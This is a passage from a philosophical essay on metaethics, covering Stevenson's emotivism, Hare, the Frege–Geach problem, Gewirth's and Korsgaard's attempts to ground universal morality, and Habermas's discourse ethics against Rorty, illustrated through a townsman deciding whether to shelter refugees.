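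He was shifting the word's praise from one set of qualities to another, not reporting how people used it, since nobody had used it in quite that sense before. If his listeners accepted the definition, they would come to admire sensitive people more and well-read people less, perhaps without noticing the influence. The words "true" and "real" are often signs of such a definition. The second visitor would have been doing the same thing if he had told the townsman that a *true* neighbour is anyone in need whom you can help.

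Stevenson gave Plato as another example. In the *Republic*, Socrates defines justice in the state as each of its three classes doing its own work, and Stevenson read this as a plea for a class system that used the honoured name of justice. He didn't condemn the definition for that reason alone. A persuasive definition can draw attention to a distinction people had missed, and a person can support one with evidence about the consequences of adopting it. But he thought it essential to distinguish persuasion from rational demonstration, and he blamed philosophers for presenting persuasion as demonstration.

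### What counts as a reason

In *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson held that a speaker can offer any statement of fact she thinks likely to alter attitudes as a reason for or against a moral judgement. The reason does not entail the judgement or make it probable. Someone who says "Close the door" may add "We'll catch cold", which supports the request without being evidence for it, since there can be no evidence for a request. Stevenson thought that reasons support moral judgements in the same way, by changing attitudes.

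So tests of logical validity apply to the reasoning by which people establish the facts, and can show that a speaker's factual claims contradict each other, but they don't apply to the step from the facts to the moral judgement. Stevenson considered extending the word "valid" to some steps of this kind, but advised against it because the word suggests a connection with truth that they don't have. Extending it would also be a persuasive definition of "valid".

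Stevenson distinguished rational methods of changing attitudes from persuasive ones. Rational methods change someone's attitude by changing their beliefs through evidence and logic. Persuasive methods, in this narrower sense, rely on the direct emotional effect of language, including tone, metaphor and gesture. In Stevenson's example, a sympathetic man and a cold one argue about public relief for the poor. They might agree about every consequence of the policy and still disagree about whether it was good. The sympathetic man could then describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that he changed the other's temperament. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this, since he thought people's personalities grow only through such contact with others. The baker's story in the camp mixes the two methods. Its facts could have changed the townsman's beliefs, and the way the visitor told it could have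 moved him further.

The 1944 description of a reason is much too broad. Suppose someone tells the townsman, truthfully, that the refugees have the same accent as a merchant who once cheated his grandfather, and he turns against them. By Stevenson's test, this is as good a candidate for a reason as the fact that the hall is empty. A lie about plague in the camp would pass too, since it is a statement about a matter of fact and likely to alter attitudes. Stevenson later conceded that his work on justifying reasons had been "seriously misleading". He came to hold that saying some facts would justify a moral judgement is making a further value judgement. On this view, a speaker can say that the accent would sway the townsman but is still a bad reason. This improves on the 1944 account, but it also means that nobody can identify the good reasons without first taking a moral view.

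### Hare on telling and getting

The encyclopedia article *Emotive Theory of Ethics* dates the theory's heyday to the 1940s and 1950s. Philosophers who wanted to condemn the horrors of the Second World War in absolute terms found it inadequate to say they were merely expressing feelings, and many turned to R. M. Hare's prescriptivism.

Hare agreed with the emotivists that moral judgements guide action and do more than describe. But in *The Language of Morals* (1952) he argued that the emotivists had confused telling someone to do something with getting him to do it. If the townsman asks what he should do and the visitor says "Open the hall", she has told him to open it, whether or not he does. If he refuses and she flatters or frightens him until he gives in, she has got him to do it. Whether she succeeds in that depends on psychology. But her instruction has a meaning that he can understand,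 question and reject, and it has logical relations to other things she might say.

Anyone who accepts the command "Take all the boxes to the station", and agrees that this is one of the boxes, must accept "Take this to the station" to be consistent, even if nobody pressures him. Hare thought moral judgements were universal prescriptions. To say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, including those in which the speaker is on the receiving end. If a townsman says that his town ought to turn refugees away, he is also prescribing that another town turn him away if his own burns down. Most people who picture this clearly will not want to prescribe it.

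This account gives argument a larger role than Ayer did, without claiming that moral judgements describe anything. Hare acknowledged its limits in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). The townsman can avoid the argument by making no moral judgement and keeping the hall shut. Or he can be what Hare called a fanatic, so devoted to an ideal of the closed community that he sincerely accepts being left in the rain for its sake.

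Hare was surely right that people can make moral judgements without trying to influence anyone, as when a woman lies awake wondering whether she ought to report her brother. Stevenson's answer was that her attitudes conflict, and that reasons help by connecting one attitude to another. If she learns that reporting her brother would get him treatment, her wish to see him well may strengthen her approval of reporting him. But Stevenson also admitted that his early essays had said too much about disagreement and too little about this kind of uncertainty. His theory depended less on influencing other people as he gave this uncertainty more weight.

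### Moral words after "if"

The English philosopher Peter Geach raised a further difficulty in the 1960s, drawing on the German logician Gottlob Frege. Moral words also occur in sentences where the speaker isn't condemning or prescribing anything. Consider this argument:

1. If it is wrong to turn the refugees away, it is wrong to pay the guards to turn them away.
2. It is wrong to turn the refugees away.
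3. So it is wrong to pay the guards to turn them away.

The argument is plainly valid. Someone can assert the first line without disapproving of turning refugees away. But if "wrong" expresses disapproval in the second line and not after "if" in the first, the word seems to change meaning, and the argument is no better than the one that used "guest" in two senses. Validity is also defined in terms of truth, and Ayer had denied that such premises can be true. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem.

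The best-known attempts to solve this problem come from expressivists, who hold that the meaning of a moral sentence depends on the attitude or state of mind it expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* (2011) describes emotivism as a precursor of this view and names Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard among the expressivists. Blackburn proposed in 1984 that the "if" sentence expresses an attitude towards combinations of attitudes, in this case disapproval of condemning the turning away without also condemning the bribe. Someone who accepts the first two lines but rejects the third then has a combination of attitudes that she herself disapproves of. Critics replied that this looks like a moral failing, whereas accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion is a logical one.

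Gibbard, an American philosopher, made the logic more explicit. He treated a moral judgement as ruling out certain combinations of facts and norms. Anyone who accepts the two premises and denies the conclusion has ruled out every complete combination, so she has no fully decided view left to hold. This reproduces ordinary logic neatly, but philosophers still dispute whether it explains why attitudes can be inconsistent or just assumes that they can. If some such account works, an expressivist can say that the first visitor's argument was logically valid in the ordinary sense.

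### MacIntyre's charge

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected that if emotivism is true, there is no real difference between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations. Following Kant, he said that treating someone as an end means offering him what one takes to be good reasons and leaving him to judge them, while treating him as a means is using whatever influence will work on him. MacIntyre thought that for an emotivist, offering reasons is just another way of using influence that works.

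Alasdair MacIntyre didn't think emotivism correctly explained what moral words mean. Someone who says "it is your duty" rather than "I want you to" appeals to a standard that is supposed to hold whatever she wants. But he believed that people in modern societies had largely lost any shared standard, and so used moral language much as the emotivists described, even though it still sounded impersonal. If he was right, they may be manipulating each other without realising it.

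The charge fits Stevenson's 1944 view quite well, since he judged reasons by their likely effect, but it fits his later view less well. In his last essay in the 1963 collection, he imagines a father who is sure his son should enter a certain profession. The father could probably get his way by lying or by presenting the facts one-sidedly. He refuses, partly because his son might find out and stop trusting him. He may also value dealing with people on equal terms, and not "manipulating" them, partly for its own sake. An emotivist can therefore distinguish manipulating the son from dealing with him on equal terms, and can care a great deal about the difference.

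MacIntyre could answer that on this theory the father's objection to manipulation is only an attitude, which he may press on others by any means that work. Blackburn's reply is that an expressivist who condemns manipulation can also condemn it in an imagined society where everyone, himself included, approves of it, and that this is all he means by saying it would be wrong whatever anyone felt. Gibbard can reply similarly that to call a consideration a good reason is to express acceptance of norms that give it weight. A speaker whose norms give no weight to accents can therefore deny that the merchant's accent is a reason, however well it persuades the townsman. A change in the theory also supports these replies. If the meaning of a moral sentence lies in the state of mind it expresses, and no longer includes its effect on the hearer, the theory does not imply that moral statements are attempts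 to influence people.

I think these replies save the distinction itself. But they provide no standard that would show a contented manipulator that he is mistaken by his own values, and MacIntyre wanted the distinction to rest on more than attitudes.

### Where Rorty differed

Stevenson's remark that personalities grow through emotional contact with others could almost have come from Rorty's lecture on human rights. But emotivism is a theory of what moral words mean, and it depends on a contrast with words that state facts. Rorty rejected that contrast. He thought that matching reality is not what justifies accepting any sentence, in physics or in ethics, so moral sentences don't lack anything that other sentences have. He could therefore credit the modern West with moral knowledge, whereas on Ayer's view there is no such knowledge.

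The two approaches also treat changes of vocabulary differently. If a man calls the refugees "vermin", an emotivist can separate the description of these people from the hostility the word adds. Rorty doubted that a neutral description exists, since "refugees" also belongs to a vocabulary that people adopted for their own purposes. He is more convincing about words such as "cruel", where it is hard to say what the word would describe without the condemnation. But the emotivist can explain exactly what happens in a persuasive definition, and can identify when a speaker has presented one as though it were a finding. Rorty could no longer do this once he rejected the distinction between facts and values.

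Stevenson and Rorty both admired John Dewey. Stevenson borrowed his account of personal moral decisions from Dewey, but complained that Dewey had never clearly distinguished the methods of ethics from those of science. Rorty counted the lack of a clear distinction among Dewey's achievements.

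## Can an argument bind every rational person to a moral conclusion?

Kantians think they can prove even a contented manipulator wrong, which expressivists can't do. They hold that anyone who acts already has commitments that lead to morality, so anyone who rejects morality contradicts himself. If they are right, the visitor could give the townsman an argument that doesn't depend on his caring about homeless people.

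### Four properties of a moral claim

People who say that a moral claim holds for everyone may have any of four properties in mind. The claim that the town should shelter the refugees might be:

- true, so that the town should shelter them whatever anyone thinks;
- justified, so that someone has shown that the claim deserves acceptance;
- binding whatever one desires, so that the townsman can't escape it by not caring about refugees;
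- persuasive to every mind, so that anyone who heard the case for it would come to agree.

Truth, justification and binding force don't obviously guarantee universal persuasion. The number of stones in a river is either odd or even, but nobody has been persuaded of the right answer. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number justifies its conclusion as fully as anything can, but a four-year-old won't follow it. A tax is due even from people who never accept that they owe it. Universal persuasion doesn't guarantee truth either, since an optical illusion can make everyone who looks at two equal lines believe that one is longer.

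Philosophers who defend objective ethics usually argue that moral claims are objective either because they can be true of the world, as scientific claims can, or because reflective people are committed to them simply as rational agents. The New York Review of Books describes both approaches in a review of a book by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Kant took the second approach.

### Kant's aim

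In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished commands that depend on what a person wants from commands that don't. "Take a coat if you want to stay dry" doesn't apply to someone who doesn't mind getting wet. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person wants, and Kant thought moral commands were of this kind. To show that such commands exist, he had to connect the moral law with the idea of a rational will, without relying on facts about human feeling. Under his best-known formula, people must act only on principles they could will as a universal law. A man who borrows money on a false promise can't will that everyone in difficulty do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises. As Williams explains in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Kant offered no inducement to be moral, because he thought acting on one would spoil the motive.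 He explained morality's authority by arguing that being a rational agent already involves accepting it.

### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Kant's derivation is notoriously difficult. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth set out one whose steps are easier to check. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he had to work around Hume's principle that statements about what is the case don't entail statements about what ought to be. So he started from judgements that an agent, meaning anyone who acts for a purpose, makes just by acting. He then asked what else the agent must accept to be consistent.

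Suppose the townsman keeps the hall locked because he wants it clean for the harvest dance. Gewirth would take him through these steps:

1. I am acting by my own choice, for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this or any other purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
4. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people ought not to take them from me, which means that I have a right to them.
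6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has the same right.

In the second step, "good" means only "worth achieving" by whatever standards the agent has, so a burglar thinks his burglary is good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice, so violence and deception can both take it away. Well-being has three levels. The most basic includes life, health, food and shelter. The second covers the conditions for keeping one's abilities intact, such as not being robbed or slandered. The third covers the means of extending those abilities, such as education and income.

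Until the sixth step, the townsman has considered only his own interests. He might try to stop there by saying he has the right because he was born in the town. But then he would have to agree that he would not have it if he had been born elsewhere. The earlier steps required him to claim the right simply as an agent, wherever he was born, so it can't depend on his birthplace.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect the rights to freedom and well-being of the people his actions affect, as well as his own. He must also help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, provided that he gives up nothing comparable by helping. A cancelled dance is not comparable to a winter without a roof, so the townsman should open the hall. If the argument works, it rules out the rival principle that people owe help only to members of their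 own community, which the first visitor's argument could not do.

### From needing something to having a right to it

Critics have mostly attacked the fifth step, where the agent concludes that he has a right to freedom and well-being because he needs them. Williams, who examined a simplified version of the argument, doubted that people must think their purposes good, since a person can want something without valuing it, but he granted that every agent wants his own freedom. He also accepted the final step, because if being an agent is enough to give one person a right, it is enough for anyone. He therefore concluded that the mistake occurs when the agent first claims a right.

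An agent who needs freedom has good reason to want others to leave him alone, and he must admit that their wish to be left alone is just as reasonable. But this only means that they have good reason to want it, given their purposes. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to comply. If two farmers at an auction both need the only plough horse, each wants the other to stop bidding. Each can admit that the other's wish is just as reasonable as his own and still raise his bid without contradicting himself.

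A defender might say that if the townsman doesn't forbid others to interfere with him, he permits them to, which he can't want. Williams answered that the townsman might make no rule at all. Silence on a matter can amount to permission only where there are laws. Williams quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Stirner was defending himself without claiming a right not to be attacked.

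MacIntyre made a related objection in *After Virtue*. He thought that claiming a right makes sense only in a society with rules about who is entitled to what, and that without such rules it would be like presenting a cheque where nobody has invented money. In *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, an admirer of Gewirth recalls ignoring him at first, possibly because of MacIntyre's objections, but later deciding that MacIntyre had attacked a position Gewirth didn't hold.

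Gewirth's most persistent defender is Deryck Beyleveld, whose book on the argument, Beyleveld (1991), classifies and answers earlier criticisms. In a later paper, *Williams' False Dilemma*, he concedes that Williams refuted the argument he examined, but says that this argument wasn't Gewirth's. On Beyleveld's reconstruction, Gewirth's argument depends on a rule that everyone who acts must accept: take the necessary means to your end, or give up the end. By this rule, the townsman must think that he *ought* to defend his freedom and well-being, unless he is willing to lose them. By the same standard, he must then think that he ought to have whatever he needs to defend them. He can't defend them once a neighbour has taken them away, so he must think that the neighbour ought not to take them.

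This is a better argument than the one Williams considered, but it is still unclear why the neighbour should care. Beyleveld says that the neighbour ought to hold back for the sake of the townsman's purposes, not his own. The farmer can likewise say that the other man ought to stop bidding for the sake of the farmer's ploughing, and the other man can agree and bid again. Beyleveld would object that nobody has to want a horse, whereas everyone who acts has to defend his ability to act. That difference means the townsman cannot avoid having his reason, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to hold back.

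Beyleveld tries to close the gap with a further argument. The townsman must defend himself because he is an agent, and a refugee must defend herself for the same reason. So both must recognise agency as an authority that gives each person's will the final say over that person, and the townsman would defy this authority if he overrode her. But the townsman can accept that agency gives each of them a reason for self-defence without accepting that it gives either a reason to respect the other's. The step from needing something to having a right to it therefore looks unproven.

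Another reason for caution is that Gewirth and Kant disagree about which principle every rational agent must accept, so at least one of them was wrong. Both claimed the same kind of necessity for their conclusions, but in *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld argues that Gewirth's principle is incompatible with Kant's command never to treat humanity merely as a means. One difference is that the rights Gewirth defends protect people from interference against their will, so a person can waive them, while Kant thought that people also have duties to themselves.

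### Korsgaard on practical identity

In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the experience of making a decision. She observes that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They need a principle to answer that question, and choosing by a principle means identifying with it. Korsgaard calls the result a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. A townsman might think of himself as a father, a believer and a good neighbour. Each identity gives him reasons, and his obligations come from what it forbids, which is why people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

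Korsgaard admits that this doesn't yet establish morality, because a person could identify with his own interests or with a narrow clan. So she asks why anyone needs a practical identity at all, and answers that human beings are reflective animals who can't act without reasons. If being a good neighbour matters to the townsman because he needs some identity to live by, then the human nature that creates this need must matter to him too. He can't regard it as worthless and still take himself to have reasons. Korsgaard concludes that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true."

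She applies this to communitarians, who object to liberalism because they think people need ties to particular communities. Someone who argues this way is pleading for all human beings, and has already moved beyond his own ties. The townsman might say that people should look after their own because nobody can live well without a community, but that reason also applies to the refugees, who have just lost theirs.

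This is an effective reply to a townsman who gives that reason, but it has two weaknesses as a proof for everyone. First, a gardener who values roses because he loves them doesn't have to value his love of roses, so it isn't clear that someone who values his ends must also value his capacity to set them. Second, a person who values his own humanity hasn't yet valued anyone else's. Korsgaard saw this second difficulty and argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, are shareable by nature and so can't be purely private. Even if she is right, the townsman could accept her whole argument and still be torn between the refugees and the town. She allows that moral obligations may not always override those of a person's other identities, and she doesn't say how to settle the conflicts.

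### Could someone decline to be an agent?

Constitutivism is the attempt to derive requirements from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch objected to every theory of this kind in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). He imagines a person who learns that he doesn't count as an agent unless he has some particular aim. The person replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim. If he needs a reason to be an agent, the nature of agency can't supply it. Similarly, someone who insists on moving a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, and the rules can't supply that reason.

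Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency isn't like chess. Playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up are all things that agents do, so there is no other activity to retreat to. And anyone who asks whether he has a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. A person can leave agency for good by killing himself. But if he does so because he has decided that he has good reason to, he is guided by reasons until the end. Ferrero concludes that a shmagent who argues his case undermines it by arguing. (Habermas looked for universal commitments in the practice of arguing itself.)

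Not everyone thinks inescapability is what matters. Being unable to leave a prison yard doesn't give a prisoner a reason to respect its rules. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, but also that both sides are wrong about where the authority of agency comes from. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues more simply that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a person can have a reason to eat without having a reason to be an animal that needs food.

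These replies show only that constitutivism might work. Ferrero says he isn't trying to derive particular moral requirements. The difficulty with Gewirth's argument remains, because the townsman is fully an agent while he locks the hall.

### Williams on reasons and motives

Williams had a different objection to requirements that bind people whatever they want. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. These include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as ordinary desires. A motive that depends on a false belief doesn't give him a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in his glass for gin has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he does.

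Williams illustrates the contrary view with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams asks what the family's claim could mean if it is supposed to be true whatever Owen wants. A reason must be something a person could act on, so Owen would have to be able to come to believe he had this reason and be moved by it. His family's "moving rhetoric" might bring that about. But anyone who thinks Owen had the reason all along must also claim that he would come to believe this by deliberating correctly. If none of his motives leads toward joining, he has nothing to deliberate from. Williams concludes that calling such a person irrational is bluff, though it can be sensible to call someone cruel or selfish.

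A Kantian can reply that Williams has assumed what he needed to prove. If reason alone can lead any deliberator to the moral law, then everyone has a motive of the right kind available, and moral reasons pass Williams's own test. So his argument doesn't refute Kant, but it means Kantians must show how any deliberator could reason their way to the moral law, which Gewirth and Korsgaard both tried to do.

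Williams's view is also less permissive than it sounds. The townsman took in a flooded family and wanted to know what had happened to the baker's son, so he very probably has a reason to open the hall that he hasn't noticed. Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation and saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion, so the baker's story could help the townsman discover a reason he already had.

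### If the townsman agrees and does nothing

Suppose that the townsman follows all seven of Gewirth's steps, finds no mistake, and leaves the hall locked. If the argument is sound, he is in a worse position than he was with the first visitor. He could escape her argument by giving up his principle about people who lose their homes, but to escape Gewirth's he would have to stop thinking of himself as someone who acts for purposes, and he can't do that while he is doing anything. He also can't plead that he has different values. If the town council opened the hall over his protests, it could tell him that it was acting on a principle he was himself committed to.

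Williams quotes Robert Nozick, who imagined showing an immoral man that something he accepts commits him to behaving morally. The man can change his behaviour, drop the belief or stop being consistent, and he cheerfully chooses the last. Williams asks what use a professor's justification of morality will be when such people break down his door and smash his spectacles. A defender will say that the amoralist ought to be convinced, whether or not he is. Williams asks what this "ought" means, since being convinced might do the amoralist no good and he may not care about contradicting himself. He thinks philosophers should worry less about what to say to the amoralist and more about what to say about him. A justification of ethics mostly benefits people who already live by it, since it can reassure them and give them insight.

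Gewirth's conclusion would be limited even if everyone accepted it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he shows at most that every rational agent must *hold* that agents have rights, which is not quite the same as showing that they have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, because a person is justified in thinking he ought to do whatever he must logically accept that he ought to do. That seems a fair answer for someone deciding how to act, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. Perhaps everyone who deliberates also has to believe that he has free will, and this wouldn't prove that he has it.

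If the step from needing to having a right fails, the unmoved townsman may not even be inconsistent. He may only be selfish.

### Why no argument moves every possible mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued in a 2008 post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, that no argument could persuade every possible mind. He reasoned that a mind is a physical system, so if one mind accepts an argument at a certain moment, someone could in principle build another almost exactly like it that rejects the argument at that moment. He illustrated this with a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor in the second mind's machinery and switches the signal from yes to no. No argument can rule out such a mind, because whether an argument persuades depends on the mind that processes it.

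This applies to science as much as to ethics. Someone who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel might use a standard rule to put the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7. Another mind could follow the same laws of probability from different starting assumptions and put it at 2/7. Removing all of a mind's assumptions would not leave anything to persuade, because the result would be no more a mind than a rock is. Yudkowsky holds that a claim can be right, in ethics as elsewhere, even though some possible minds would never accept it. He thinks people find the possibility of such minds alarming because they suppose that if some minds could never accept that the sky is blue, its being blue is just an opinion. He also warned AI designers not to assume that a sufficiently advanced system must arrive at the true morality by itself.

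This counts against only one of the four properties, persuasiveness to every mind, which Gewirth never claimed. He could say that the mind with the grey man in it contradicts itself, much as a faulty calculator gives wrong answers. But in Yudkowsky's comparison, the mind that expects white balls is mistaken because of what is in the barrel, and it is harder to say what would make a mind mistaken about the refugees.

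### Truth without agreement

Moral realists answer that moral facts make such a mind mistaken. If they are right, these facts provide a universal ground of a different kind from Kant's. The guard in Bosnia would be wrong whatever he wanted and however well he reasoned, so a realist doesn't have to find a contradiction in his thinking. Enoch, for instance, is a realist who rejects constitutivism.

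Rorty complains that moral knowledge never seems to move people like the guard. Realists reply that the guard's refusal to listen is no more evidence that he is doing nothing wrong than a smoker's indifference is evidence that smoking is safe. Rorty agreed that moral claims can be true whatever people think, so the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can do more than justify a claim by the standards of some audience. Realists can grant that people all argue from the standards they have, and add that some standards are better than others at leading people to the truth. But they must then explain how anyone could tell which standards are better, and patterns of agreement and disagreement do count as evidence on that question.

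How strongly moral disagreement counts against realism depends on why people disagree, not only on how many do. Many defenders of slavery profited from it or believed falsehoods about the people they enslaved, so their views are easy to explain even if there is a moral truth about slavery. Realism faces a harder problem when people who know the same facts, reason carefully, and have nothing to gain still disagree. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that much moral disagreement reflects different ways of life. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

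One test is whether people disagree less after they correct factual errors and set aside their own interests. If they do, and societies that had little contact with each other arrive at similar views, realism becomes more plausible. The agreement supports realism much less if conquest, trade or shared human emotions explain it equally well. If well-informed and disinterested people remain divided about how much a town owes to strangers and how much to its own poor, either there is no fact of the matter or people can't detect it. A realist may accept the second option, but the townsman still couldn't use that fact to decide what the town owes.

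Disagreement is more awkward for Gewirth because he claimed that nobody can reject his principle without self-contradiction, and it should be possible to point out a contradiction. According to the abstract of Beyleveld's 1991 book, the argument had yet to gain full acceptance because its method and logic had been misunderstood. Many early critics may have misunderstood it, but that explanation becomes less convincing each time a careful reader works through Beyleveld's reconstruction and still can't see why needing something gives her a right to it.

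## Does arguing commit a speaker to claims valid for everyone?

Ferrero's remark that a shmagent undermines his case by arguing for it is close to the idea behind Habermas's moral theory. Gewirth started with a single agent and his needs, and had trouble deriving anyone else's rights from them. Habermas started instead with two people talking, and thought that anyone who seriously tries to convince another person has already accepted certain obligations to that person and to everyone else with a stake in the question.

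### What a speaker claims

Suppose the first visitor says, "The hall is empty, and you ought to open it." In her introduction to Habermas's *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998), a collection of his essays on language, Maeve Cooke explains that someone who speaks in order to reach an understanding makes all three kinds of validity claim at once, to truth, to rightness under the norms that apply, and to sincerity. Usually one claim is explicit and the others are implicit. The townsman can reject any of them. He might answer that the hall is full of grain, that the town owes strangers nothing, or that the visitor only wants the camp off her own meadow. In each case she owes him a reason, and he can accept it or offer a better one.

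Stevenson took "you ought to open it" to express approval and invite the listener to share it. Habermas agreed that it doesn't describe a fact the way "the hall is empty" does. But he thought the speaker still makes a claim she may have to defend, and that the townsman understands her only if he knows roughly what a defence would look like.

### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas called it communicative action when people coordinate their actions by getting each other to accept such claims. In strategic action, a person treats the other's response as an effect to bring about by whatever means work. Strategic action can be open, as when a visitor offers to pay rent for the hall, or it may have to be hidden, as when he forges an order from the duke.

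Habermas held that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. This is convincing for deceit but less so for threats. A forged order works only if its recipient takes it for a sincere command from someone entitled to give it, and nobody would fall for forged orders in a country where people never issued real ones. A man who threatens to burn a hall unless the town opens it needs the townspeople to understand and believe him, but he doesn't need to seem in the right.

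When the townsman disputes a claim, the visitor can turn to strategic means, walk away, or argue. If they argue, they enter what Habermas called a discourse, in which they stop pressing for a decision and consider only the reasons for and against the disputed claim.

### What arguers take for granted

People in a discourse assume that nobody with something to contribute has been excluded, that everyone has the same chance to speak and object, that participants mean what they say, and that only the better argument sways them. Real arguments rarely come close to meeting these conditions. Habermas argued that participants rely on these assumptions anyway, since they lose confidence in a conclusion when they find out that one of the assumptions was false. For example, people would have less confidence in a council's unanimous vote to keep the hall shut if they learned that the clerk had locked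 the dissenters out.

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Habermas illustrated this with sentences that sound wrong. A man can say he convinced his neighbour with good reasons, but it is odd to say he convinced him with lies. He would have to say he talked him into it. It would be just as odd for a council to say it had convinced itself by silencing those who disagreed.

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, Habermas's colleague in Frankfurt, had already used such oddities as the basis of an ethics. He relied on the idea of a performative contradiction, in which what a person says conflicts with something he must assume in order to say it. "I do not exist" is the standard example. Apel's argument runs roughly as follows:

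1. A sceptic denies that he has to treat other people as equal partners in argument, and gives his reasons.
2. By giving reasons, he asks his hearers to judge them on their merits, and not to agree out of fear or deference.
3. So he treats his hearers as people who are entitled to question him and to reject what he says.
4. This is what he denied, and any further argument he gives will put him in the same position.

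Apel thought this applied even to someone thinking alone, since she tests her thoughts against objections others could raise. He concluded that ethics has an ultimate foundation that nobody can dispute without relying on it. Habermas used the same kind of argument but claimed less for it. He regarded his list of assumptions as an attempt to spell out what competent speakers already know how to do, and thought it could contain mistakes, as a grammar book can.

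A sceptic might refuse to argue. Habermas answered that the sceptic can stay silent in a seminar but can't stop living among people who make and answer claims every day, except through an isolation that would destroy him. This resembles Ferrero's reply that nobody can opt out of agency, and it has a similar limit, since the townsman can haggle, promise and gossip with his neighbours every day without ever speaking to a refugee.

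### From the rules of argument to a moral principle

Habermas drew two principles from this material. According to the discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a discourse. The principle of universalisation spells out this agreement for moral norms, which are valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences and side effects that general observance would probably have for each person's interests.

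Kant's borrower asks himself whether he can will that everyone in difficulty make false promises. Habermas would have him ask the lenders whether they could accept that rule. If the rule were that towns keep their halls for their own people, the refugees would have to accept a winter without shelter, and it is hard to see why they would do so freely. A rule that towns must take in everyone who comes might also fail, if it would leave the poorest townspeople hungry. Habermas doubted that anyone could settle such questions by imagining what others would say, so he wanted real discussions wherever possible.

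Habermas said that two premises commit anyone who argues about a norm to the principle of universalisation. The first is that anyone who argues accepts the assumptions about inclusion, equality, sincerity and freedom from force. The second is that anyone who argues about a norm knows what it means to justify one. Habermas never set out in full the steps from these premises to the principle, and in the 1990s he described the principle more cautiously, as a hypothesis that would explain how people argue about norms.

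The weakest step goes from how people must treat each other while they argue to how they must treat each other afterwards. A landlord can give his tenant a fair hearing about a leaking roof, answer every point honestly, and still evict him the next day. Silencing the tenant would have contradicted something the landlord assumed in order to have the discussion, but evicting him afterwards does not. The second premise has to close this gap, and it can do so only if justifying a norm already means showing that everyone it affects could accept it. Many people have thought that one justifies a norm by showing that God commanded it or that one's ancestors lived by it, and although they may be wrong, they aren't contradicting themselves.

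The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer found a related gap in the rules of argument. As Cormick (2020) recounts in *Habermas, Rorty, and the Problem of Competent Interlocutors*, Wellmer granted that a rational person must not suppress arguments or ignore objections, but denied that she must therefore argue with everyone. In his view, refusing is irrational only if she is afraid of what the other person might say. Cormick borrows an example from Mattias Iser, in which a stranger on the street says that your jacket doesn't match your trousers and proposes that you take it off. You owe him neither compliance nor a debate.

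Bigots can exploit this gap. Rorty pointed out that someone who wants to exclude women or black people from serious conversation can give reasons, such as the claim that these people have a distorted view of reality. The philosopher Daniel Kalpokas objected that the bigot contradicts himself if he argues this with the people he is excluding. Cormick answers that the bigot can avoid this by arguing about them only with people like himself. The town council could hold an honest and courteous debate about the refugees without inviting any of them. Habermas would say that the debate wasn't open, since it left out the people most affected. That is a good criticism, but it relies on the moral principle that the derivation was supposed to establish.

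### Rorty's competent audience

Rorty replied in "Universality and Truth", an essay in *Rorty and His Critics* (2000). He agreed with Habermas that reasoning is something people do together in conversation, but denied that conversation has a built-in aim of convincing everyone. The only ideal it presupposes, he wrote, is being able to justify one's beliefs to a competent audience, and "everything depends upon what constitutes a competent audience".

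Rorty observed that, in practice, everyone divides the human race into those who share enough of their beliefs for a useful conversation and those who don't. Nobody tries to defend her beliefs about justice to Attila the Hun, or trigonometry to three-year-olds. A surgeon doesn't stop to justify an operation to Christian Scientists, or to Chinese physicians who would rather use acupuncture. Rorty suspected that philosophers who talk of justifying their beliefs to Nazis really want to educate the Nazis until they become people worth arguing with.

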